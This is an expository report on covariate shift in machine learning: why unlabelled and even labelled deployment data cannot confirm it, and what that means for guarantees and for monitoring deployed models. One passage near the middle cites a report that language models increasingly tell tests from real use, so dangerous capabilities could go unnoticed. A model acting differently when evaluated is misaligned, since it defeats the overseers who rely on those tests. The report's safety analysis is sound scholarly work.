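# Covariate shift as an untestable assumption: why guarantees for learned models depend on well-specified models

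## What covariate shift assumes, and why safety researchers worry about it

Covariate shift is the assumption that, between a predictive model's training and its use, some inputs become more common and others rarer, while each input keeps the same relationship to its correct output. Statisticians call a model's inputs its covariates. One example, from *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), is an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. The paintings look different from the photographs, but the correct label for a picture of a chair is still "chair".

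Guarantees about a model's performance on changed data need an assumption such as covariate shift, because training examples alone provide no information about a world that may have changed in any way.

### The setting and its terms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem with two probability distributions over inputs x and correct outputs y. Labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs, come from the training distribution, p0. The examples the model is used on come from the deployment distribution, p*. Developers usually have many labels from p0 and few or none from p*, since getting a label may require a biopsy, or waiting several years to see whether a borrower repays.

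Amodei and colleagues want a model to perform well often on p*, and they want the system to detect when it performs badly so that it can switch to cautious behaviour or ask a person. A system can achieve one of these aims without the other. For example, a speech recogniser that garbles a noisy recording but flags the transcript as unreliable has already done a large part of what safety requires.

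The probability of meeting input x together with output y splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how common the input x is, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct output for that input. Under covariate shift, p(x) can change from p0(x) to p*(x), but p(y|x) stays fixed, so p0(y|x) = p*(y|x) for every x.

A change in p(y|x) is usually called concept shift. When a person who used to report newsletters as spam starts wanting to read them, the correct label for the same message changes. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) reserves the term for cases where the input distribution stays the same, but the broader usage, which covers any change in p(y|x), is more convenient because inputs and relationships often change together. Label shift uses the opposite factorisation, p(y) · p(x|y). The classes become more or less common,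 while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. At the start of an influenza season, more patients have influenza, but those who have it cough and run fevers much as influenza patients did in the spring.

### A two-input example

Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, where x = 1 means a machine's warning light is on and y = 1 means the machine has a fault. In training, the light is on half the time, so p0(x=1) = 0.5. There is a fault in 90% of cases when the light is on, so p0(y=1|x=1) = 0.9, and in 30% of cases when it is off, so p0(y=1|x=0) = 0.3. The model predicts y = x. In deployment, the light is on a quarter of the time, so p*(x=1) = 0.25.

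| Input x | Correct output y | Prediction | Share of training cases | Share of deployment cases, if covariate shift holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right | 0.450 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| 0 | 0 | right | 0.350 | 0.525 |

A model's risk on a distribution is its expected loss on that distribution. With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. The two rows of wrong predictions add up to 20% in training and 25% in deployment. The error rate rises, even though the covariate shift assumption holds, because deployment contains more of the input whose label is hard to predict. Retraining would not lower it, because y = x is still the best available prediction for both inputs.

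The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, which is {0, 1} for both training and deployment. The density ratio, p*(x)/p0(x), measures how much more common an input is in deployment than in training. It is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for x = 1 and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for x = 0. If the training data had contained no cases with x = 0, the ratio would have no finite value there, and three quarters of the deployment cases would have no relevant training labels.

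The 25% figure depends on p*(x), which anyone can learn by watching how often the light is on during deployment, and on the 0.9 and 0.3, which come from the training data. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from the observable distributions, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. The deployment risk in the example is identifiable under covariate shift, but without that assumption 25% is only one of many possible values.

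### An assumption from survey sampling

*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) credits Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, with starting the formal study of covariate shift. Shimodaira was considering sample surveys and designed experiments, where the inputs in the data follow a different distribution from the inputs in the population. He asked how much each observation should count when fitting a model for the population. He found that, in large samples, unweighted fitting is best if the model is correct, and weighting by the density ratio is best if it is not.

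In these applications there is often a good reason to believe the assumption. An experimenter who decides to test more high doses than doctors prescribe changes p(x), but not how patients respond to a given dose. A company that installs a model in a new hospital or country has no obvious reason to believe it. Patients, instruments and diagnostic habits may all differ at once, and some of these differences change p(y|x).

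### The argument of 2016

Amodei and colleagues discussed this statistical work in a paper on AI accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of AI systems. The paper proposes five research problems, including robustness to distributional change. Section 7 covers that problem and reviews two standard ways of using training data to support claims about deployment.

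One way to handle covariate shift is reweighting, which weights each training example by its density ratio so that the training set imitates the deployment distribution. Another is to assume a well-specified model, meaning a model family that contains the true relationship p(y|x). One model in that family is then the best predictor under both the training distribution p0 and the deployment distribution p*, and the only remaining worry is that we can't estimate it precisely from finite data. For neural networks, the paper suggests measuring that imprecision with the bootstrap, which refits a model on resampled copies of its training data and records how much the predictions vary.

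Both approaches depend on covariate shift, the assumption that p(y|x) is the same under p0 and p*. Reweighting changes how often each input occurs but not the training labels, so it reproduces p* only if those labels are still right. A well-specified model family contains the true conditional distribution under p0, which also holds under p* only if p(y|x) has not changed. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption "very strong" and "untestable", and its untestability is what troubles them from a safety perspective.

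Covariate shift is a strong assumption because p*(y|x) = p(y|x) has to hold at every input x. In the warning-light example, that means two equalities; for an image classifier, it means one for every possible image. The assumption is untestable because unlabelled deployment data provide information about p*(x) but not p*(y|x). In the example, a wiring fault that switched off half of the warning lights would also produce p*(x=1) = 0.25, but it would break covariate shift because the machines with unlit lights would now include some whose lights would otherwise be on.

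This report calls the assumption "untestable" for developers who have few or no labels from deployment. The word would be too strong for developers who could collect those labels freely. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the assumption a little more cautiously as "typically unverifiable in practice without explicit testing".

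### Silent failure

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares learned models with ordinary software. A compiler rejects code that passes a function the wrong type of input, and many other errors trigger a warning when the program runs. A learned model usually has no such check on whether its data still resemble the training data, so it returns a prediction even when they don't. The paper describes this as a tendency of machine learning systems to fail silently.

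Failing without warning is worse when the model is highly confident. Amodei and colleagues observe that a speech system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. They imagine a classifier that gives a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for human inspection, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of electricity. In their running example, a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet tries to wash one with soap. Safety checks that rely on learned models can fail in the same way. For example, a vehicle might use its vision system to check whether the road is clear, even though that system's inputs may be far outside its training distribution.

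Rabanser and colleagues detect shift by testing statistically whether training and deployment inputs have the same distribution. On image data, they found that such tests worked best on the outputs of a classifier already trained on the task. But the tests only detect changes in the input distribution, p(x), many of which are harmless, and without labels the researchers could not compute the error rate on the new data directly. To judge whether a shift did damage, they proposed obtaining true labels for the examples that looked most unlike the training data, which is sensible but still requires labels.

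Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, report that teams still commonly track shifts in the inputs because labels are absent or late, and that detecting a shift still does not show them how it affects the model. They point out that the same observed shift can come from a change in the population or from a defect in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. The faulty warning lights above are an example of such a defect.

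The reverse case, in which p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, is worse. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies certificates for systems that answer only when they are sufficiently reliable, notes that density ratios then contain no corrective signal. Every ratio equals 1, so reweighting returns the same reassuring estimate as before.

### Weaker assumptions and stated contracts

Amodei and colleagues looked for less problematic assumptions. One option is to model the whole distribution of inputs and outputs and assume that some other part of it stays fixed, such as p(x|y) in label shift. They consider such assumptions typically more testable, and the example supports this. In the training data, the light is on for 75% of machines with a fault and 12.5% of machines without one. If those two figures stay fixed, the overall share of lit lights must lie between 12.5% and 75%, whatever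 the mix of faulty and sound machines. A deployment in which 90% of lights were on would therefore refute label shift without any labels, but covariate shift is compatible with any share. The disadvantage is that models of the whole distribution are even more fragile when they are misspecified, meaning that the model family does not contain the true distribution.

The authors consider misspecification the normal condition, because nature is often more complicated than the models people write down. Very large neural networks and other expressive families may reduce the problem, but even a family of all possible computer programs would not remove it. With finite data, a learner can choose only among programs up to some length, and the true relationship may need a longer one. A shift in the inputs can then make the problem worse by multiplying the family's approximation error by the density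 ratio, which later work calls misspecification amplification. In the example, an error at x = 0 would count 1.5 times as much in deployment as in training.

As an alternative, the paper proposes partially specified models, which assume some features of the distribution and leave the rest open. For example, such a model might assume that the output is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and that the noise averages zero at every input, without assuming anything about the noise's shape. Econometricians estimate these models from moment conditions, which are equations that require certain averages to be zero at the true parameters. This is a weaker assumption than covariate shift because the spread of the outputs around the line may change in deployment, though the average output at each input must still stay the same. Most of the approach's development had taken place in econometrics,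 and the paper leaves open whether it could handle complex tasks or would yield only simple models and conservative predictions.

A related proposal, unsupervised risk estimation, aims to warn of inaccurate predictions rather than prevent them. It tries to estimate a model's risk on a distribution from unlabelled inputs alone, making assumptions only about the model's errors. If the model cannot predict well on the new data, a correct method only has to report that the risk is high.

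These proposals share the idea of a contract, borrowed from software design. A contract is a stated condition under which a system is guaranteed to work. Most learned models have an implicit contract that they need to perform well only if the training and deployment distributions are identical. The paper describes this condition as rare in practice and difficult to check, and favors weaker contracts that are easier to reason about.

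Covariate shift is a weaker assumption than identical distributions, because it allows p(x) to change, but it is harder to check. Unlabelled data can refute a claim of identical distributions by showing that the inputs have changed, but they can never refute covariate shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires the assumption behind any method for shifted data to be "testable, plausible, or enforced by data collection". In a designed experiment, data collection enforces the assumption. For most deployed models, the most anyone can do is argue case by case that it is plausible.

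Developers of language models face covariate shift whenever they test a system before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that test conditions differ from real use and that models have become more likely to distinguish between them, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tries to narrow the gap by having a new model respond to the openings of real past conversations. It still describes its forecasts of misbehaviour as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

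## Why unlabelled deployment data cannot confirm the assumption

Suppose a developer knows exactly what the training distribution p0(x, y) is and how common each input is in deployment. This is more than anyone could learn from a finite number of labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, but it does not constrain p*(y|x), the relationship between inputs and correct outputs in deployment.

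The proof is short. Choose any conditional distribution r(y|x) and define the deployment distribution as

p*(x, y) = p*(x) · r(y|x)

For each x, the probabilities r(y|x) add up to 1, so summing p*(x)r(y|x) over y gives the p*(x) that the developer observed. The training distribution does not involve r, so it stays the same. Every choice of r therefore agrees with everything the developer knows. Covariate shift is the choice r(y|x) = p0(y|x), and the data cannot distinguish it from the others.

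The same argument limits statistical tests. The probability of drawing a particular set of training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs depends on p0(x, y) and p*(x), but not on r. A test that uses only these data will therefore raise an alarm equally often whether or not covariate shift holds. If its designer limits false alarms to 5%, it will detect violations at most 5% of the time, however many unlabelled inputs it uses.

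An engineer may still learn something from a change in the inputs. If half the warning lights in a factory go dark overnight, she may suspect the wiring. But her suspicion comes from what she knows about factories, and a colleague who believed the machines had just been serviced could conclude from the same lights that there were fewer faults.

### Five readings of the same warning lights

In the warning-light example, the light is on for half of the training cases and a quarter of the deployment cases, and the model predicts a fault exactly when the light is on. Write a for p*(y=1|x=1), the chance of a fault when the light is on in deployment, and b for p*(y=1|x=0), the chance of a fault when it is off. The model's error rate in deployment is then

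0.25 · (1 − a) + 0.75 · b

Under covariate shift, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, as in training, which gives 25%.

Label shift gives a different answer. It assumes that the light is still on for 75% of faulty machines and 12.5% of sound ones, and that only the share of faulty machines, q, has changed. The observed share of lit lights then determines q:

0.75 · q + 0.125 · (1 − q) = 0.25, so q = 0.2

The model misses the quarter of faulty machines whose lights are off (5% of all machines) and raises a false alarm for the eighth of sound machines whose lights are on (10% of all machines), so its error rate is 15%.

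| What happened | a | b | Share of machines with a fault | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.90 | 0.30 | 45% | 25% |
| Label shift | 0.60 | 0.07 | 20% | 15% |
| Wiring fault switched off half of the lit lights at random | 0.90 | 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| Best case | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 | 75% | 100% |

In all five rows the training data are the same and a quarter of the deployment lights are on. Intermediate values of a and b produce every error rate between 0% and 100%. The best and worst cases are far-fetched, but the first three rows are ordinary events, and their error rates differ enough to change what an operator should do. An operator who can tolerate an error rate of 20% should keep the model after a label shift and withdraw it after either of the other two events.

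### Estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result for methods that have to work for any classifier. Such a method can identify deployment accuracy if and only if p0(x, y), p*(x) and the assumptions about the shift together leave only one possible p*(y|x) (Proposition 1).

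The "if" part holds because p*(x) and p*(y|x) together determine the accuracy of every classifier. For the "only if" part, suppose that the outputs are 0 or 1 and that two candidates for p*(y|x) remain, r1 and r2. Take the classifier that predicts 1 wherever r1 gives y = 1 a higher probability than r2 does, and predicts 0 everywhere else. At every input where the candidates differ, this classifier is more likely to be right under r1 than under r2. Its accuracy is therefore higher under r1, so no single estimate can be correct for both candidates.

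In general, checking a model requires as much knowledge as building a good one. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is as hard as identifying the optimal predictor.

The condition that the method must work for any classifier matters, though. Suppose the engineer knew that either a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, or no deployed machine had a fault, so that a = b = 0. The model's error rate would be 25% in both cases, so she could state it without knowing which was true. A model that never predicts a fault would have an error rate of 45% in the first case and 0% in the second. Methods that estimate error without labels, including the one the same paper proposes, have to rely on some special feature of the classifier or the shift.

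Corollary 1 follows directly and states that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with two classes whose inputs follow different normal distributions. The deployment inputs are a mixture of the same two distributions in new proportions. This could be a label shift, in which one class became more common, or a covariate shift, in which the inputs typical of that class became more common while each input kept its old label probabilities. If the classifier's error rate differs between the two cases, a method that is right in one will be wrong in the other. Garg and colleagues claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because an increase in mistakes on one class can exactly cancel a decrease on the other, but the corollary needs only one classifier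 for which they differ.

### What a check on the inputs can refute

Unlabelled data can still be used to check whether p(x) has changed. If the light were still on half the time, it would be on in about 50 of 100 deployment cases, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 25 is five standard deviations too low, so the training and deployment distributions almost certainly differ. The comparison is harder with images or text, but the statistical tests that Rabanser and colleagues studied serve the same purpose.

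Such a result has no bearing on whether covariate shift holds, because p(x) changes in the same way in every row of the table. In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche (2026) explains why no input distribution can count against the assumption, as long as the training data cover the deployment inputs. For any such p*(x), multiplying p0(x, y) by the density ratio p*(x)/p0(x) gives a joint distribution that has p*(x) as its input distribution and satisfies covariate shift.

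Label shift is different. If p(x|y) stays fixed, the deployment inputs must be a mixture of the input distributions of the classes:

p*(x) = Σ p*(y) · p0(x|y), summing over the classes y

This is why the share of lit lights in the example must lie between 12.5%, if every machine is sound, and 75%, if every machine is faulty.

Label shift restricts the distribution of inputs more tightly when there are more possible inputs than classes. Suppose the light could also flicker, and did so for 10% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones. Under label shift, 10% of lights in deployment would then flicker, and any other share would refute label shift. With k classes, only k − 1 class proportions can vary freely to match the whole distribution of inputs.

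Tasche studies an algorithm that guesses the new distribution of labels, computes the distribution of inputs this guess implies, and adjusts the guess step by step to find the closest match to the observed distribution. The gap between the implied and observed distributions never grows, but it may stop shrinking before it reaches zero, which suggests that label shift alone could not have produced the observed inputs.

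Label shift is therefore more testable than covariate shift, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, but only because data can refute it. Passing the check does not establish label shift, since the observed 25% of lit lights is well inside the permitted range in all five rows of the table, and label shift is true in only one of them. If covariate shift happened, the light is on for 50% of faulty machines instead of 75%, so label shift is false, but the check still passes. A failed check can also mislead, because p0(x|y) has to be estimated with a model when the inputs are complex, and errors in that model may have caused the failure.

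If the inputs cannot show which of the two assumptions holds, the reasons for preferring one must come from elsewhere. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual causal reasoning, in which covariate shift is natural when the inputs cause the output, and label shift when the output causes the inputs. In these machines a fault turns on a warning light, so label shift is the better first guess, although the wiring fault would violate that assumption.

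Another possible reason to assume covariate shift is how the training data were selected. Tasche notes that covariate shift follows if the chance that a case enters the training data depends only on its input, and that in some applications it is the only reasonable assumption. For example, a hospital might choose patients for biopsy based only on age and scan result. If the model has both as inputs, p(y|x) is the same among patients with biopsies as among all patients. But if doctors also order biopsies for people who look unwell, and nobody records that impression, p(y|x) differs between the two groups.

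### Assumptions that allow both kinds of shift

Real changes in data often fit neither covariate shift nor label shift. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model whose inputs include age and symptoms. A disease does not cause a patient's age, and symptoms do not cause the disease, so neither causal direction holds for all of the inputs. Several recent papers therefore look for assumptions that include both kinds of shift.

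Factorizable joint shift, the subject of Tasche's paper, assumes that the density ratio for inputs and outputs together splits into a factor for the input and a factor for the output:

p*(x, y)/p0(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

In a factorizable joint shift, the ratio of the deployment density to the training density is u(x)v(y), where x is the features and y is the label. If v is constant, this is covariate shift, and if u is constant, it is label shift. Any factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

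Factorizable joint shift is more believable than either of its special cases, covariate shift and label shift, but Tasche points out that the deployment inputs do not determine it uniquely. In the warning-light example, the training odds of a fault are 9 to 1 when the light is on and 3 to 7 when it is off. A factorizable joint shift multiplies both odds by the same unknown number, v(1)/v(0). If this number is 1, the error rate is 25%, as under covariate shift, and if it is 1/6, the error rate is 15%, as under label shift. Over all positive values, the error rate runs from about 14.8% to just under 75%. This rules out the most extreme outcomes, but few operators could act on a range that wide.

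To get a single answer, Tasche adds the constraint that v(y) must equal p*(y)/p0(y), the change in how common each class is. For the warning lights, this gives label shift and 15% again. The data could not determine a single answer without this constraint, and nobody can check the constraint from the inputs either.

Cheng and colleagues instead divide the inputs into group features x1, such as age, and other features x2, such as symptoms. Their group-label shift assumption is that p(x2|y, x1) stays fixed. Within an age group, sick patients show the same symptoms as before, but the mix of ages and the rate of illness at each age may both change. The assumption covers label shift, and it covers covariate shift when only the group features change in frequency.

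For binary outputs, they model the density ratio as exp(α_y + β_y · x1), with separate parameters α_y and β_y for each class. Write g(x) for p0(y=1|x), which the training data reveal. The density ratio of the inputs is then

p*(x)/p0(x) = exp(α_0 + β_0 · x1) · (1 − g(x)) + exp(α_1 + β_1 · x1) · g(x)

For patients of one age, the two exponentials are fixed numbers, so the density ratio is a straight-line function of g(x). Two patients of that age whose symptoms give different values of g(x) provide two equations for the two unknown exponentials. Repeating this at enough ages recovers all the parameters, and with them p*(y|x).

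Cheng and colleagues call the conditions for this easy to verify. A developer can verify that g(x) varies with the symptoms at enough different ages. That shows that the parameters are unique if the model is right, but not that sick patients of a given age still have the same symptoms. The straight line offers a partial check, since the model is wrong if the density ratio for patients of one age follows a curve when plotted against g(x).

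Choosing the group features involves a similar compromise. Moving more features into x1 weakens the assumption, because less has to stay fixed. If every feature belonged to x1, the assumption would hold automatically, but no symptoms would be left to vary within a group, so the parameters would no longer be identifiable.

### When covariate shift holds and learning still fails

Unlabelled data cannot confirm covariate shift. Even a developer who knew that covariate shift held could not always learn a good predictor, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). They examine which assumptions guarantee that a learner given labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs can come close to the lowest deployment risk in a given family of classifiers.

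Besides covariate shift, they examine two assumptions. One is that the input distributions are similar from the family's point of view. To measure the distance d between them, take any two classifiers in the family, find the set of inputs on which they disagree, and compare how probable that set is in training and in deployment. The largest difference over all pairs is d. The other assumption is that a single classifier does well on both distributions. Its measure is λ, the smallest sum of training risk and deployment risk that any classifier in the family achieves. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, presents an earlier bound that connects these quantities for every classifier in the family:

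deployment risk ≤ training risk + d + λ

A small d and a small λ together are therefore enough for a family of limited complexity. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift combined with only one of these conditions is not enough.

For the first pair, Ben-David and colleagues use training and deployment points that alternate along a line. With twelve points numbered 0 to 11, the training inputs are the six odd points, all with label 0, and the deployment inputs are the six even points, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because a single rule labels every odd point 0 and every even point 1. Each classifier in the family predicts 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right.

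The points alternate, so any interval on which two such classifiers disagree contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. So d is 1/6, and with more points it can be arbitrarily small. But the classifiers that make no mistakes in training predict 0 at every odd point and get at least five of the six deployment points wrong.

A better learner would not solve this problem. In a second possible world, the even points have label 0 as well, but the training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs are the same as in the first. A classifier gets each even point right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. Covariate shift holds and d is small in both worlds. Only λ differs. It is 5/6 in the first world and 0 in the second, and it depends on deployment labels that the learner does not have.

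A two-point example illustrates the other pair. All training inputs are at a point a and have label 1, and all deployment inputs are at a point b further to the right. Whether b has label 1 or 0, some cut-off classifies both points correctly, so λ is zero, but the learner has no information about which label b has. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) state the general theorem in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*: for suitable distributions, and for any learner and any sample size, there is a labelling for which the learner's error rate is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

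In these constructions, the training and deployment inputs never overlap. Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving every missing point a tiny probability in training would change nothing essential. If b made up one training input in a million, its label would be identifiable under covariate shift, since unlimited training data would eventually reveal it. But a developer with 10,000 training examples would have a 99% chance of never seeing b.

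This also explains how Amodei and colleagues can call the covariate shift assumption "very strong" while Ben-David and colleagues call it "rather weak". It is a strong claim about the world because it has to hold at every input. But it helps a learner little when the same input rarely occurs in both samples, because almost any labels are then consistent with it.

A natural remedy is to require more overlap and a simpler task. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (2012), showed that even this may require impossibly large samples. Their result, as Ben-David states it, assumes covariate shift and a density ratio of at most 2 at every input. It also assumes that the learner knows a very simple family, with VC dimension 1 (a standard measure of a family's complexity), that contains a classifier with no deployment errors. Let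 ε be the error rate the learner may have beyond that perfect classifier's, and δ the probability with which it may fail to achieve this. For some such families, no algorithm can succeed if the number of labelled and unlabelled examples together is below

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is less than 1/2. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400 possible values. With ε = δ = 0.1, the learner would need more than 10^60 examples.

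Suppose that a random half of all possible inputs have label 1 and the other half have label 0. Training inputs come evenly from both halves, but deployment inputs come from only one. The density ratio is 2 on that half and 0 on the other, and either "always 1" or "always 0" is a perfect classifier in deployment. To find out which, the learner needs an input that appears in both the training and deployment samples. As in the birthday problem, this is unlikely until the samples are roughly as large as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

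Real tasks are rarely this patternless, since similar images usually have the same label. Ben-David shows that an assumption of this kind makes learning possible with a number of examples that doesn't depend on |X|. If the boundaries between classes run mostly through regions where inputs are rare, a learner can give each deployment input the label of its nearest training example. The guarantee includes an error term that shrinks as m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of training examples and d is now the number of features. With ten features, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many examples. The guarantee also requires one more assumption that the developer has to justify.

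### Inputs outside the training support

The problem is worse for inputs that the training distribution cannot produce. Within the training support, a developer knows p0(y|x) and is unsure only whether it still applies. Outside that support, there is no p0(y|x) to observe, and assuming that the relationship has stayed the same does not provide one. Garg and colleagues therefore define covariate shift to require that the deployment support lie within the training support.

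Suppose every light in the training data had been on. The developer would know that a = 0.9 and, under covariate shift, could use this value in deployment. But b would remain unknown, and three quarters of the deployment cases depend on it, so the error rate could be anything from 2.5% to 77.5% even though covariate shift holds.

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, prove a related result about representations, the internal encodings a model uses to make predictions. They compare a representation learned from the training distribution with a constant one, which encodes every input identically and so discards all information. For every deployment distribution outside the training support on which the learned representation does better, there are many on which it does strictly worse. No choice made from training data alone is therefore safe for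 all of these distributions.

Unlabelled data are more useful for checking whether deployment inputs stay within the training distribution's support than for checking covariate shift. If the training distribution contains only lit lights, a single unlit one in deployment proves that the inputs have left its support. The evidence is less clear with photographs. Almost every photograph is new, so novelty alone doesn't show whether the training distribution could never have produced it or just happened not to.

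Some methods try to restore the overlap by learning a representation in which the training and deployment inputs look alike. Ruan and colleagues do this with captions. A photograph and a sketch of a dog may have similar captions, so a model trained to match images with their captions tends to encode the two similarly. This works if the captions keep all the information the task needs, which is an assumption about labels as well as inputs.

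Making training and deployment inputs look alike does not guarantee that a model will work in deployment. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives a counterexample in which the representation has the same distribution in training and deployment and the training error is low, but the model still fails in deployment. Matching can fail because unlabelled inputs do not show which deployment cases belong with which training cases. For example, a representation could align the faulty machines of one factory with the sound machines of another, and the two sets of inputs would still match perfectly.

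## What labels from deployment can and cannot establish

Unlabelled deployment inputs do not determine p*(y|x), so the natural next step is to label some of them. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate how often a particular model is wrong in deployment. But without further assumptions, no number of labels can establish that p(y|x) is the same in training and deployment at every value of a continuous input.

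### Measuring one model's error rate

Suppose a developer picks n deployment cases at random, finds the correct output for each, and counts the model's mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to be from its expected value. Applied to the error rate, it gives

P(|observed error rate − true error rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, both ε and the right-hand side are 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(40)/0.005, which rounds up to 738 labels. This number does not depend on the model, the kind of input or the kind of shift, because the bound uses only whether each prediction was right.

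The labeled sample must be random, though. If a hospital has biopsy results only for the patients its doctors were worried about, it can measure the model's error rate for those patients but not for everyone else. The developer must also choose the model before seeing the labels. If she uses the labels to choose among 1,000 candidates, she would need 2,120 of them to estimate all the candidates' error rates at once within the same margin.

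The error rate alone isn't enough to determine whether covariate shift holds. In the warning-light example, the model's error rate is 25% under covariate shift. If only 60% of machines with lit lights and 20% of those with unlit lights had a fault, the fault rates would have changed for both inputs, but the error rate would still be 0.25 · 0.4 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 25%. A developer who cares only about this model may not mind, though the change could matter for other models.

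### Covariate shift as conditional independence

To test covariate shift itself, statisticians pool the labelled examples from training and deployment and add a variable e, which is 0 for a training example and 1 for a deployment example. Covariate shift then means that, for every x,

p(y | x, e = 0) = p(y | x, e = 1)

In other words, y is conditionally independent of e given x. Once the input is known, learning where the example came from gives no more information about the correct output.

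If the input is unknown, knowing whether an example comes from training or deployment can still help predict its label. Under covariate shift, 60% of the machines in the training data have a fault, compared with 45% in deployment, because fewer deployment lights are on. To test whether covariate shift holds, the developer therefore has to compare training and deployment fault rates separately for machines with lit lights and machines with unlit lights, rather than compare the overall rates.

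This is easy when there are only two possible inputs. Of 738 labelled deployment cases, about 185 would have the light on and 553 would have it off. By Hoeffding's inequality, these would give the two deployment fault rates to within about 11 and 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence in both at once. That is enough to distinguish covariate shift from the label shift considered earlier, in which the fault rates are 60% and 7%. More generally, *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that whenever x has a finite or countable set of values, there are tests that keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit at every sample size and detect any violation given enough data.

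"Enough data" can be an enormous amount when there are many possible inputs because, as in Ben-David and Urner's result, the same input has to turn up in both samples. The extreme case is a continuous input, such as an exact temperature, for which the data contain only one observation at each value (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025, *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*). The developer then has to compare outputs at inputs that are close together and assume that the relationship between input and output varies little from one to the next.

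### Why no test works for every continuous distribution

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. A test is valid at level α if its false-alarm rate is at most α under every distribution for which the hypothesis is true. Its power against a particular violation is the probability that it raises an alarm when that violation is present. For variables with a continuous joint distribution, a test of conditional independence that is valid at level α for all such distributions has power at most α against every violation, whatever the sample size.

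A valid 5% test can therefore do no better than an alarm that ignores the data and goes off at random 5% of the time. Shah and Peters call a hypothesis with this property "untestable", which makes precise the word that Amodei and colleagues used. The covariate shift assumption is untestable in this sense even when a developer has plenty of deployment labels.

Two imaginary factories illustrate the idea behind the proof. Each machine has a sensor reading x between 0 and 1, recorded to unlimited precision.

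At every reading in factory A, 30% of the training machines and 60% of the deployment machines have a fault, which is a large concept shift. In factory B, a machine has a fault exactly when the thirtieth decimal digit of its reading is odd, as it is for 30% of the training machines and 60% of the deployment machines. The readings otherwise have the same distribution as in factory A. Covariate shift holds in factory B because the same rule connects readings to faults in training and deployment, and only p(x) has changed, in a digit nobody would think to examine.

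A test that does not use the thirtieth digit cannot distinguish the factories. If it raises an alarm in 90% of samples from factory A, it also raises one in 90% of samples from factory B, where every alarm is false. To keep false alarms to 5% in factory B, it has to miss the concept shift in factory A at least 95% of the time. A test that does use the thirtieth digit will fail in the same way if the rule depends on a late enough digit, and such a digit exists for any given test and sample size.

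Shah and Peters turn this idea into a general proof by writing the variables in binary and appending the digits of one tested variable to the end of the conditioning variable. This moves each data point only a tiny distance but makes the tested variables conditionally independent. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) give another proof in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, showing that arbitrarily small movements of this kind can turn any continuous distribution on a bounded range into one where conditional independence holds.

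The violations can be large. In factory A, about half of the sound machines have an odd thirtieth digit, while in factory B none do. Anyone who knew which digit to check could tell the factories apart after looking at a handful of machines.

### Whether the theorem covers training and deployment data

Shah and Peters state their theorem for three continuous variables, but they note that the proof requires only the conditioning variable, which is x here, to be continuous. The result therefore holds even though e has only two values and y is often a class label, so it also covers tests of whether two conditional distributions are equal.

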